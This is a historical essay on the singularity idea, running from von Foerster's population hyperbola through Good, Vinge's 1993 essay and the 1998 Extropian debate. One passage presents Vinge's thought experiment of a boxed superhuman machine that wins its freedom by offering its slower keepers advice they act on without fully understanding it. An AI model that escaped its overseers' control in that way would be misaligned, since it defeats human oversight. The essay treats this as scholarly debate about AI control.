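# The technological singularity in popular futurism: how the idea was framed and received, from Vinge to 2026

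## What "singularity" meant before it became popular

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological change, usually driven by superhuman intelligence, breaks the patterns of earlier human history. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge brought the term to a wide readership in a 1983 magazine column and a 1993 essay. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later made it famous with charts that projected computing power decades into the future. Institutes, conferences and blogs grew up around the idea, and many of the people involved were transhumanists, who believe that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits. By the summer of 2026, the heads of some large technology companies were saying that the singularity had begun.

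Before "singularity" became popular, some people used it to mean fast change, some a future that nobody can foresee, and some a runaway process of machines designing better machines. The word came from mathematics and physics, where its meanings are stricter, and much of the later confusion started with what writers carried over from those fields.

### The word in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no defined value or stops behaving regularly. The function 1/x equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, and it has no value at x = 0. A function can also have a singularity without becoming infinite. The absolute value of x is 0 at x = 0, but its graph has a corner there and therefore no slope. The theory of complex numbers includes a more extreme kind, the essential singularity, and the standard example is e^(1/z) at z = 0. This function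 grows without limit as z approaches zero from the positive side and shrinks toward zero as z approaches from the negative side. Inside any circle around zero, however small, it takes every complex value except zero infinitely often.

In physics, the best-known singularity lies at the centre of a black hole. For a non-rotating black hole of mass M, a standard measure of the curvature of space-time is 48G²M²/(c⁴r⁶), where r is the distance from the centre, G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. As r approaches zero, this expression goes to infinity and the equations of general relativity can no longer be used to make predictions. Most physicists take this as a sign that the theory does not apply there.

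The event horizon, by contrast, is the surface from within which no light escapes. It lies at r = 2GM/c², a radius of about three kilometres for the mass of the Sun. The curvature there is finite, and for a very large black hole it is small. An outside observer cannot see past the horizon, but a traveller who crosses it meets no breakdown of physical law there. Popular accounts often confuse the horizon with the singularity, for example by warning that nobody can see beyond the singularity, which is a description of a horizon.

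In slides for a talk at the Accelerating Change conference, Vinge (2005) explained the choice of word by analogy to both mathematics and physics. He took from mathematics the loss of some regularity, which need not involve anything becoming infinite, and from physics the idea of a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know. The common objection that nothing real grows to infinity therefore does not apply to his version. But it is relevant to any version based on a growth curve, where the kind of curve matters a great deal.

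### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth follows the equation

dx/dt = kx, with the solution x = x₀·e^(kt).

The quantity grows by a constant percentage per unit of time, so it always takes the same time to double (0.693/k). It can become enormous, but it is finite at every date, and no date on the curve is special.

Hyperbolic growth follows

dx/dt = kx².

Here the percentage rate is kx, which rises as x rises. Dividing both sides by x² and integrating gives 1/x₀ − 1/x = kt, and hence

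x = x₀/(1 − k·x₀·t).

The hyperbola goes to infinity as t approaches 1/(k·x₀), where its denominator reaches zero. If x₀ = 1 and k = 0.02, the exponential and the hyperbola both start out growing at 2 per cent a year. After 25 years the exponential has reached 1.65 and the hyperbola 2. After 40 years they are at 2.2 and 5, and after 49 years at 2.7 and 50. At year 50 the exponential is still about 2.7, but the hyperbola is undefined.

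The physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, recommends plotting 1/x against time as a simple way to recognize hyperbolic growth by eye. A hyperbola then becomes a downward-sloping straight line, and the singularity is the date at which the line reaches zero.

### The population equation of 1960

The most famous hyperbola of this kind describes people. In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published an article in *Science* with the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". The usual models of the time had crowding slow a population down, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle. The three authors proposed the reverse for humans. People communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population acts more and more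 like a single player in a game against nature, and its growth per head goes up with its size. They fitted this assumption to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and obtained

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost a pure hyperbola, and it diverges in mid-November 2026. The exact day, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The fitted date had a margin of five and a half years either way.

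For 1960, the time left is 66.87 years. Raising that to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and the division yields 2.79 billion people. For 2020, with 6.87 years left, the formula gives 26.6 billion.

| Year | Population on the 1960 curve | Actual population, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion |

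The population on such a curve doubles in about half the time that remains. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, puts the doubling time at about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months at the end of 2025.

Accounts disagree on when the equation failed. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) dates the start of the divergence to within a few years of the equation's publication, and *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the evident divergence to the late 1970s. The historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also interviewed, says around 1993. Much of the disagreement disappears once growth rates are separated from headcounts. The curve requires a growth rate of 1.5 per cent in 1960, 2.1 per cent in 1980 and 14 per cent in 2020. The real rate peaked at a little over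 2 per cent in the 1960s and dropped below the curve's rate during the 1970s. But the headcount started above the curve and took another two decades to fall below it. *Science* ran the headlines "Is Doomsday on Target?" in 1975 and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987, both listed in a bibliography compiled by the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the population was still ahead of the model in 1994, at the halfway point.

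For some twenty years, then, population totals kept matching the curve after the mechanism behind it had stopped working. According to the 1960 article, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Although the estimates had been tightening for a millennium, the curve was still wrong by a factor of more than three in 2020.

The date also depends heavily on which years go into the fit. Using data that reach back to 10,000 BCE, Yakovenko found that the growth pattern before 1700 extrapolates to a singularity in 3130, and the pattern from 1700 to 2000 to one in 2030. He attributes the change of pace to the Industrial Revolution, which even the best curve drawn in 1700 would have missed. After 2000 the plot of 1/N bends away from the axis, and Yakovenko now expects the population to peak at 8.23 billion around 2030. This is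 also an extrapolation, and the United Nations projects the peak about half a century later.

There is also a mathematical reason to distrust the infinity. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the hyperbola from a more general equation with positive feedback, using an approximation that holds only while the feedback term is small. Near the singularity that term is large, so the derivation no longer supports the formula in the region where it goes to infinity, much as general relativity breaks down at the centre of a black hole.

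Von Foerster did not expect an infinite population, and TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported this when his article appeared. Cohen criticizes the model for leaving no room for people to choose smaller families, which they did. That is true of the equation, but the article ended by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism to hold the average family at just above two children. The complex-systems researcher Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, goes further in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) and reads it as a demonstration that past data cannot predict a system able to regulate itself. This may overstate how methodical a playful article was, although the article did propose a way to regulate population.

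This equation and the technological singularity share vocabulary but are only loosely linked. Vinge's 2005 reading list includes a later physics paper on finite-time singularities in population and economic data, which he remarks comes upon strangeness in the near future from a very different direction. He treated the demographic work as a parallel, and the word "singularity" had entered discussions of technology by another route.

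### From von Neumann to Vinge

The earliest known use of "singularity" for technological change is in an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, a founder of computing and game theory and his friend of 25 years, about the quickening pace of technology and of changes in how people live. This acceleration seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

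Ulam's famous sentence mentions neither intelligent machines nor a date. It is also unclear whether "singularity" was his word or von Neumann's, because Ulam put von Neumann's preceding remark in quotation marks but not this one. Vinge's reading list credits the term to von Neumann, which is plausible but unproven. In the preceding remark, von Neumann expressed the fear that civilization might come to value abstract science less, and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". Ulam did not connect this remark about changing values to the one about accelerating technology.

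On the following page, Ulam described von Neumann's way of forecasting from history as a sort of "analytic continuation", a technique for extending a function beyond the region where it is known. The technique cannot pass through singularities, so a mathematical reader could infer that the singularity is where history stops being a guide, although Ulam does not say so. He reported that von Neumann's forecasts before and during the Second World War were mostly right, but that the new calamity von Neumann thought extremely likely soon after the war never came.

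The British mathematician Irving John Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, brought machines into the idea with his paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The paper grew out of talks in October 1962 and January 1963, according to the author's note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. It argues that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. Later writers speak of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves AI systems, including itself, and each gain helps produce the next. They also tend to start the process earlier, from artificial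 general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can.

Good's steps establish that better machines could follow, but not how fast. If the first redesign takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many redesigns fit into four years. If every redesign takes two years and adds 10 per cent, ability grows exponentially and no date stands out. If the gains themselves keep halving (10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent), ability levels off a little more than a fifth above where it started. Good wrote "unquestionably" without distinguishing these cases, and much of the later dispute is about which one applies.

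Good was hopeful about such a machine and thought it was urgent to build one. The paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building it early, and Good thought it more likely than not that one would exist before the end of the twentieth century. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. That condition is an early, offhand statement of what researchers now call AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals and values that people intend.

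Vinge applied the word to machine intelligence in a short piece for the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, a popular magazine of science and science fiction. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach a singularity, and people could see no further past it than into "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He was partly complaining as a novelist that writers could no longer set a realistic story among the stars more than a century ahead, unless they put a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* wrongly dates the column to January 1993, two months before Vinge presented his better-known essay. This leaves out a decade in which the idea circulated mainly among readers and writers of science fiction.

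### Three readings of one word

By 2007 "singularity" had enough different uses that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, sorted them in an essay called "Three Major Singularity Schools". He gave each school a modest "core claim" and a much bolder "strong claim".

Accelerating change is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so people who judge the future by the recent past expect too little change. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, which forecasters can use to predict when a given technology will arrive.

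Yudkowsky called Vinge's school "event horizon", though "prediction horizon" is a plainer term. Its core claim is that minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind, and stranger than any number of new gadgets could make it. In the strong version, the future becomes wholly unpredictable, because anyone who could predict what a smarter mind will do would have to be just as smart.

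Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence explosion school. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, until the process rapidly reaches superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field.

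The core claims are broadly compatible, but the strong claims contradict one another. A forecaster who extends today's computing curves to 2099 assumes that they will continue unchanged after superhuman minds arrive. But if the prediction horizon is real, nobody can know what happens after that point, and if there is an intelligence explosion, the curve should bend sharply upwards once machines do the research. The horizon and the explosion also conflict, because anyone who hopes to build a superintelligence with particular goals assumes that at least its goals are foreseeable. This is similar to how a weak chess player can predict that a grandmaster will win without being able to predict the moves.

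In a 2010 overview of singularity models, Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University, listed nine meanings, though he too found that they cluster around these three. One of the others, an inflection point at which growth stops accelerating and begins to slow, is nearly the opposite of the popular idea. Another, literally infinite progress at a finite date, had few if any defenders.

A growth equation makes the differences more exact. In dx/dt = kx^p, x is the level of technology or intelligence, and p measures how strongly it feeds back on its own growth. If p is 1, growth is exponential and has no mathematical singularity, so any date for one depends on a threshold the forecaster picks. If p is above 1, there is a singularity at a finite date. If p is below 1, growth continues but its percentage rate falls. An intelligence explosion can be very fast without p exceeding 1, if k is large.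 The prediction horizon does not depend on p, because a single mind beyond human understanding would be enough to create one.

The 1960 equation is closest in structure to an intelligence explosion, because in both of them each gain speeds up the next. Its failure is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it may seem, because population growth slowed when people chose to have fewer children, and that has no obvious counterpart in the design of machines. The failure does undermine confidence in any predicted date, however well the curve behind it fits past data.

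### Frames

People who hold different readings of the singularity also tend to disagree about what anyone should do, and the media scholar Robert Entman's definition of framing helps to describe that disagreement. Entman wrote in 1993 that to frame an issue is to select some aspects of it and make them more salient, to promote a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. His example was the Cold War frame in American news, which presented foreign civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral charge and support for the other side as the remedy. A text need not contain all four.

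Ulam's sentence states little more than a problem. Vinge's 1983 column gives a problem (an unintelligible future) and a cause (minds greater than ours), but offers a remedy only to novelists. Von Foerster's article explicitly proposes population control as a remedy, which most retellings leave out to focus on the date. Good's paper comes closest to a full frame. It argues that human survival is at stake and that people should soon build a machine that can secure it, provided they can control the machine. That condition is easily lost when the paper is excerpted. organism.earth's page *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* ends the passage at "the last invention that man need ever make", just before the clause about keeping the machine under control.

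## Vernor Vinge's essay of 1993 and the first debate about it

Ten years after his *Omni* column, Vinge presented the idea of the singularity to an audience of space engineers at Vision-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held in Westlake, Ohio, on 30 and 31 March 1993. The organizers wrote in the foreword to the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), that they wanted keynote speakers who had made major contributions in two fields. Vinge qualified as a mathematician and computer scientist and as a well-known novelist. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

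### Four routes and a runaway

Vinge listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Developers might build computers that are "awake" and smarter than people. A large computer network might wake up, together with its users, as a single superhuman entity. Computers and their users might become so closely connected that the users would count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. He saw the number of routes as a further reason for confidence, since only one has to work. But the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, as he acknowledged, so a stall in hardware would delay all three.

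Vinge also drew his date from hardware, by extending the steady curve that computing power had followed for decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The curve shows only when machines might match the raw power of a brain. Vinge expected the software to be tricky and to involve many false starts, so he thought self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than a brain.

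Vinge's case for runaway growth in intelligence rests on how quickly different processes can test ideas. Natural selection tests a change in an animal by whether the animal lives or dies. People can imagine the results of an action before taking it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would surpass human thought by as much as people had surpassed other animals. Superhuman minds could also create still more intelligent minds, each sooner than the last. He called this an "exponential runaway", although growth with ever shorter intervals is closer to hyperbolic.

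Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he expected only more new technology than society would ever properly absorb. He therefore thought von Neumann had used the word in a different sense, since von Neumann seemed to mean ordinary progress. Vinge also expected the trigger to be a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers, who might believe they were only adjusting the parameters of a model that had always been unresponsive.

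Vinge returned to the novelist's complaint from his 1983 column as evidence that the approach of the singularity was already visible. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". Galactic empires had once seemed to belong to a posthuman age, and now even interplanetary ones did. The complaint is good evidence that the genre had become difficult to write, but weaker evidence about the future, because a novelist needs characters whom readers can understand and a forecaster does not.

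### Competition and confinement

Vinge concluded that people could not prevent the singularity: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He reasoned that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that forbids such advances only ensures that someone else gets them first. He thought this would be true even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it. His argument is strong against a ban that some parties can escape, but weaker against an agreement whose members can check on one another, which he did not discuss.

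The symposium's closing panel took up the same point. Carol Stoker, who worked on Mars exploration at NASA's Ames Research Center, asked whether anyone wanted to be in a world where machines put people out of business. According to NASA's published transcript, the virtual-reality pioneer Myron Krueger replied that there was a competition to get to "this place you don't want to go", and nobody on the panel proposed a way to stop it.

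Eric Drexler, who had popularized molecular nanotechnology, had argued that people could confine superhuman machines behind physical barriers or rules and examine their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that the prisoner, given some years of their own time, could surely think of "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. At that ratio, one minute for the masters is almost two years for the prisoner, and five days are more than 13,000 years.

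The thought experiment assumes the keepers act on advice they do not fully understand. Keepers who used only what they could check would be safer, but they would get less out of the machine, and a less careful rival might overtake them. Vinge made a similar argument about building rules into the machine's mind, as in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competitors would prefer the dangerous kind. He gave no evidence for this. His case depends on how much safety measures reduce a machine's ability, because competitors have little reason to drop a measure that barely reduces it.

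The prisoner in the house has only the advantage of faster thought, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity". He expected such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which at a million to one is tens of thousands of years of thought. "Strong superhumanity" would be a difference in kind. To illustrate this, he asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight for a dog's mind run at very high speed. He thought most speculation about superintelligence was based on the weak form, but that thinking about the strong form would produce the best guesses about the world after the singularity.

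Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University and another keynote speaker, did not accept so sharp a distinction. He said on the panel that more memory and speed make a mind smarter, because it can then take on problems too big for others. The moderator, Geoffrey Landis, answered that relativity would have been an impressive achievement even if it had taken Einstein fifty years. The disagreement matters for the forecast because a hardware curve can at best predict when fast minds will arrive. Strong superhumanity also needs a better design, and no curve in the essay measures progress in design.

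### What the essay said about values

Vinge discussed human values in the essay from the start, mostly as things that people might lose. He named human extinction as one possibility, then suggested that it might not be the most frightening one. He thought a superhuman mind would probably consist of many competent parts, some as intelligent as a person. A few might only process signals. Others might be very like people, but with a single-minded dedication that would count as mental illness today. These humanlike parts might be the closest thing to human beings left.

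He contrasted this with the "Meta-Golden Rule", an idea he attributed to Good and paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Most of his friends did not believe in it, he wrote, because it is hard to say what a superior being would gain by following it. But he thought that if people managed to follow the rule themselves, that might indicate something about how plausible kindness to inferiors is in this universe. He clearly remembered hearing of the rule in the 1960s but could not find where Good had stated it, and he asked readers for help in his bibliography. Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), a slightly shorter text of the essay, omits the rule but keeps the warnings about extinction and humanlike components.

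Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification (IA), raising human intelligence with computers, networks or biology instead of building a separate machine mind, would be safer. He thought it would probably also be easier, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems in the human case. He wrote that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get top marks in any written intelligence test. His proposals included combining computer tools with an artist's judgement, decision systems that take guidance from their users as well as giving it, and nerve-to-silicon links for artificial limbs. He also suggested experiments that would give animal embryos access to simulated neural structures while their brains were forming.

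Vinge also proposed that chess tournaments admit teams of people and computers, to find out whether a team could beat either alone. Garry Kasparov organized such a match in 1998, and for some years teams did beat the best programs. The programs then improved until a human partner added little, so in chess, at least, intelligence amplification was a stage on the way to machines that do better by themselves.

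By the end of his list, Vinge was no longer confident that IA was safe. One of his informal reviewers had told him that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". People carry millions of years of evolutionary baggage that makes them treat competition as deadly, and a machine designed from scratch might be more benign. In his 2005 slides, Vinge credited a version of this warning to his friend Mike Gannis and suggested ways to reduce the danger. Governments could not ban secret military research on IA, but they could encourage public research. Vinge also wanted as many people as possible to benefit from IA, because he regarded humanity as a whole as an existing source of greater-than-human wisdom.

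In the last part of the essay, Vinge supposed that everything goes well and concluded that even this would threaten what people value. An immortal mind that stayed the same size would, after a few thousand years, resemble a repeating tape loop more than a person. To avoid this it would have to grow, and Vinge asked what fellow-feeling the enlarged mind could have with the person it had once been. If fast networks let minds copy and merge parts of themselves, and expand or shrink to suit the task, it would also be unclear where one self stops and another starts.

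Vinge concluded that the new era would be "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame is based on the idea of separate, unchanging minds connected by slow links. He still thought that some ethics would apply, perhaps with rules for distinguishing self from others by the bandwidth of their connection. This fits poorly with the essay's earlier pages, where he used the ordinary standards of good and evil, by which extinction and servitude are frightening, to explain why anyone should care how the singularity begins.

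### The first listeners

The NASA audience questioned the idea almost at once, mostly about competition. Moravec told the panel that companies would automate step by step until no people worked in them. He expected the companies to then compete with one another, while taxes on them supported a retired humanity. Krueger saw no reason for machines without a reproductive drive to compete, and suspected that they would cooperate and stagnate unless someone programmed them otherwise. Vinge answered that the first successful robots would probably come from makers with a motive to make them competitive.

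According to the notes in NASA's proceedings, participants in a workshop with Moravec asked whether practically immortal beings would keep any instinct for survival. Some wondered whether a huge collective mind might become bureaucratic, or whether machines able to give themselves pleasure at will would lose interest in everything else. These objections challenge the picture of an expanding machine civilization, but they don't contradict Vinge's claim that it would be hard to foresee, and the range of possibilities they raised, if anything, supports it.

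### The Extropian discussion of 1998

Five years later the economist Robin Hanson organized a more systematic examination. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), he wrote that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to test any one claim. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept, and 13 did. Those who did not included Good, Moravec, Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Vinge replied to the comments, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join a debate on the mailing list of the Extropians, an early group of transhumanists. Many of the 13 commenters were transhumanists or science-fiction writers, so most of the criticism came from people who already took the idea seriously.

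In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that progress after that would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He remarked that earlier audiences had mostly doubted that a machine could match a human mind, while this one mostly doubted that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

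#### Could anyone foresee what posthumans would do?

Hanson argued that a creature with human-level cognition can understand higher levels in a general way, though perhaps slowly. The comparison with a goldfish trying to understand people is misleading because a goldfish cannot reason about anything in general terms. He also complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for many clever people who might otherwise have thought about the subject. Sandberg had compared its effect to a believer ending a discussion with "It is the Will of God".

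The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that if nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody has a reason to prefer one way of bringing it about to another. But he thought some things were predictable. People would build the first superintelligence and could influence its values, and a being with great power would then shape the world to fit those values. Forecasting the result would therefore require asking what its makers were likely to want and whether they were likely to make a mistake.

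Another participant, Hal Finney, reversed the point of the popular comparison between people and insects. A butterfly understands nothing of human life, but it avoids a person as it would any large animal, which is often the right response. Lice and cockroaches have lived off people for millennia without understanding them. Similarly, people might predict a few coarse features of posthuman behaviour but miss nearly everything else.

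Vinge wrote that his intuition still favoured the strong claim, but that over the previous five or ten years he had come to find Hanson's more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, but have extraordinarily good intuition supplied by a vast unconscious system. He also agreed that speculating about such minds could be a matter of life and death if the change came slowly enough for people to act. This left him with a much weaker claim than that of a wall across the future, though one much easier to defend.

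#### Would economics and selection still apply?

Economics and evolutionary theory are the obvious places to look for coarse predictions, if any are possible, because both can be used to make claims about competitors without describing what they think. Bostrom expected that if there were several independent agents after the singularity, economic rationality would make their behaviour partly predictable, although he suspected that there might be only one. Finney suggested that Hanson's reasoning from selection was a coarse prediction like the butterfly's.

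Vinge attached a short 1996 essay, "Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?", to his replies. In it he accepted competition but doubted that it had to be cruel. Bacteria exchange genetic material across a wide range of types, so a losing strain may pass on what made it useful. When a business fails, few people die, and others can take over what it had learned. He imagined networked minds competing in this way, with the losers continuing to take part. Losers would fare better under this arrangement, but selection would continue, since the methods that spread would still be those that worked. The essay therefore supports Hanson's case that familiar theories would remain useful.

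Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen, used the comparison with companies to argue that superhuman intelligence had, in a sense, already arrived as a product of language, money, writing and law. He had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, and he noted that a chief executive's decisions rely on more information processing than any one mind could do. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford argued that those who raced ahead would still depend on everyone else for physical necessities. Vinge thought that those ahead would soon have their own infrastructure.

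#### How fast could growth be?

Hanson considered speed the central issue. In *Singularity* (1998), a message to the list, he wrote that most thoughtful people would accept superhuman AI and an unimaginable world given a billion years. In his view, Vinge's radical step was to expect superhuman AI within a few decades and the transformation of the world within a few years after that. Vinge had supported this by comparing natural selection, human thought and computer simulation. Hanson took the comparison to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors behind it, and he argued that economic growth didn't fit this pattern. Growth had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and its rate had not changed much over the previous century even though computing had become enormously faster.

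Finney defended Vinge by shifting attention from speed to the amount of computing power. He argued that in 1998 all the world's computers made up a small fraction of its total brainpower, so they could hardly have affected growth yet, but within a few decades they would make up most of it. Hanson replied that even then, an economy growing as fast as its computing power would double about every two years, or grow roughly 41 per cent a year. That is more than ten times the normal growth of the world economy, but it might still fall short of the change Vinge described.

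Yudkowsky made a bolder argument. In his illustration, researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and once computers do the research, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. This is the fastest of the cases that Good's argument had left open. Hanson answered that if more thinking produced faster improvement, the tripling of the human population since 1930 should have shortened the doubling time, and it had not. He also doubted that doubling the number of hardware researchers would halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky then said that the example only illustrated positive feedback. His real case rested on better minds as well as faster ones, but Hanson could find nothing in it to show how much faster progress would be with better minds.

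Hanson's own model allowed for explosive growth. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998) explained growth through the supply and demand of investment capital. In the familiar slow mode, people's preference for having things now rather than later limits the rate of return. In a fast mode, only the world's total wealth limits investment. Historical trends suggested a switch to the fast mode in roughly another century and a half, and a new technology could bring it sooner only by raising returns very sharply. In a further message headed *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) complained that proponents of the singularity had neither made clear what it was nor offered a coherent argument for it.

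The philosopher Max More doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow human-level AI, or that everything would then change within weeks. Vinge still expected an extremely fast transition, but he called a slow one "ever so much safer" and hoped for it. Yudkowsky had argued that the singularity was both good and nearly inevitable. Vinge admitted that he wanted to agree, but he was wary of his own enthusiasm because many of the most successful ideologies had combined those two claims, whether or not they were true.

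In mid-September, Vinge ranked the possibilities on the list. He put a very abrupt singularity first and no singularity at all second, because people would fail to manage the complexity of their software. Hanson gave up trying to focus the debate. He concluded that by "singularity" Vinge meant little more than that big changes would come with superhuman minds, and that Vinge would not defend his opinions on timing. This fairly describes the two claims in the replies, although Vinge had promised much more in his 1993 essay. The exchange appeared in a transhumanist anthology fifteen years later as *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (2013), by Brin, Broderick and colleagues.

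### Signs of success and failure, and the record to 2026

Vinge considered from the beginning what people would see if he was wrong. At an August 1992 Thinking Machines workshop on building a machine that thinks, participants disagreed widely about the brain's computing power. Some thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of it. Others suspected that single neurons compute so much that the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, the smaller gap closes in fifteen years and the larger in fifty, well beyond 2030. In the pessimistic case, Vinge expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate increasingly complex design work. This would look like a golden age but also be the end of progress, as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted.

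By 1998 Vinge thought that software was the likelier obstacle. He proposed, half in jest, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", Moore's law being the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. If H is the effectiveness of the hardware and E the greatest possible effectiveness of the software that runs on it, then

E = a·log H, where a is a constant.

When H doubles at regular intervals, E rises by only the same fixed amount each time. A millionfold improvement in hardware therefore brings only twice the gain of a thousandfold improvement. Vinge used the law to work out which signs people should watch for, and he added more in the 2005 slides. He did not claim that the law was true, and he admitted that he had not said how to measure the effectiveness of software.

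| Sign | What it would indicate | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware curves level off in the early 2000s | No singularity | Clock speeds stalled around 2005, but total computing power kept growing through parallel chips |
| Demand for hardware falls behind Moore's law | No singularity | AI developers wanted more advanced chips than manufacturers could supply |
| Large software projects keep failing | No singularity | Many still failed, while AI wrote a growing share of new code |
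| Engineers turn to non-deterministic, biological methods for the most powerful systems | Singularity | Trained neural networks became the standard method in AI |
| Lasting technological unemployment | Singularity | Not visible in overall employment |

The sign about biological methods has held up best. In 1998 Vinge wrote that if this sign appeared, people might describe the most powerful systems in animal terms within ten or fifteen years. Fourteen years later, in 2012, a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and researchers soon adopted the technique throughout AI. Vinge had described something similar on the NASA panel in 1993, when someone asked how a being could design a mind more intelligent than itself. He replied that "design" might be too strong a word. Programmers would let their tools generate partial solutions, keep those that worked well and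 never fully understand the result, much as parents do not fully understand their children.

Clock speeds stalled close to the date Vinge had given for the pessimistic case, but for a different reason. Faster chips produced too much heat, so manufacturers used more processors in parallel instead. Murphy's Counterpoint is harder to judge. Language models do need multiplied computing power for each further step in accuracy, roughly as Vinge's formula suggests, but those steps have proved very useful in practice. The formula doesn't cover how useful each step is, which is what matters. The absence of the unemployment he predicted counts against him for now, because he expected it to appear before the singularity, as a symptom of its approach.

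Vinge's later statements kept the forecast but paid more attention to what could go wrong. In the 2005 slides, he called the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic future and distinguished a "soft takeoff", lasting years, from a "hard takeoff", which might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. He saw many reasons for hope in a soft takeoff but found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one, which might come as the climax of an arms race. He had described such a race in 1998, with two states, each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence wins permanently, spying on each other and taking ever greater risks in the final hours.

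In a 2007 talk for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, Vinge considered what would happen if the singularity never came. He imagined an "age of failed dreams" in which software never catches up with hardware, and described three possible histories: a return to the nuclear arms race, a long and peaceful golden age, and a cycle of collapses and recoveries. He recommended self-sufficient settlements in space as insurance. He had already chosen cheap transport to low Earth orbit when the moderator at the 1993 symposium asked the panellists which technology they would most like to have.

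In "Signs of the Singularity", a 2008 essay for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, Vinge wrote that he would still be surprised if the singularity had not happened by 2030, barring a catastrophe. He added a fifth route to it, "Digital Gaia", in which the processors embedded in everyday objects become a superhuman network. He died in March 2024.

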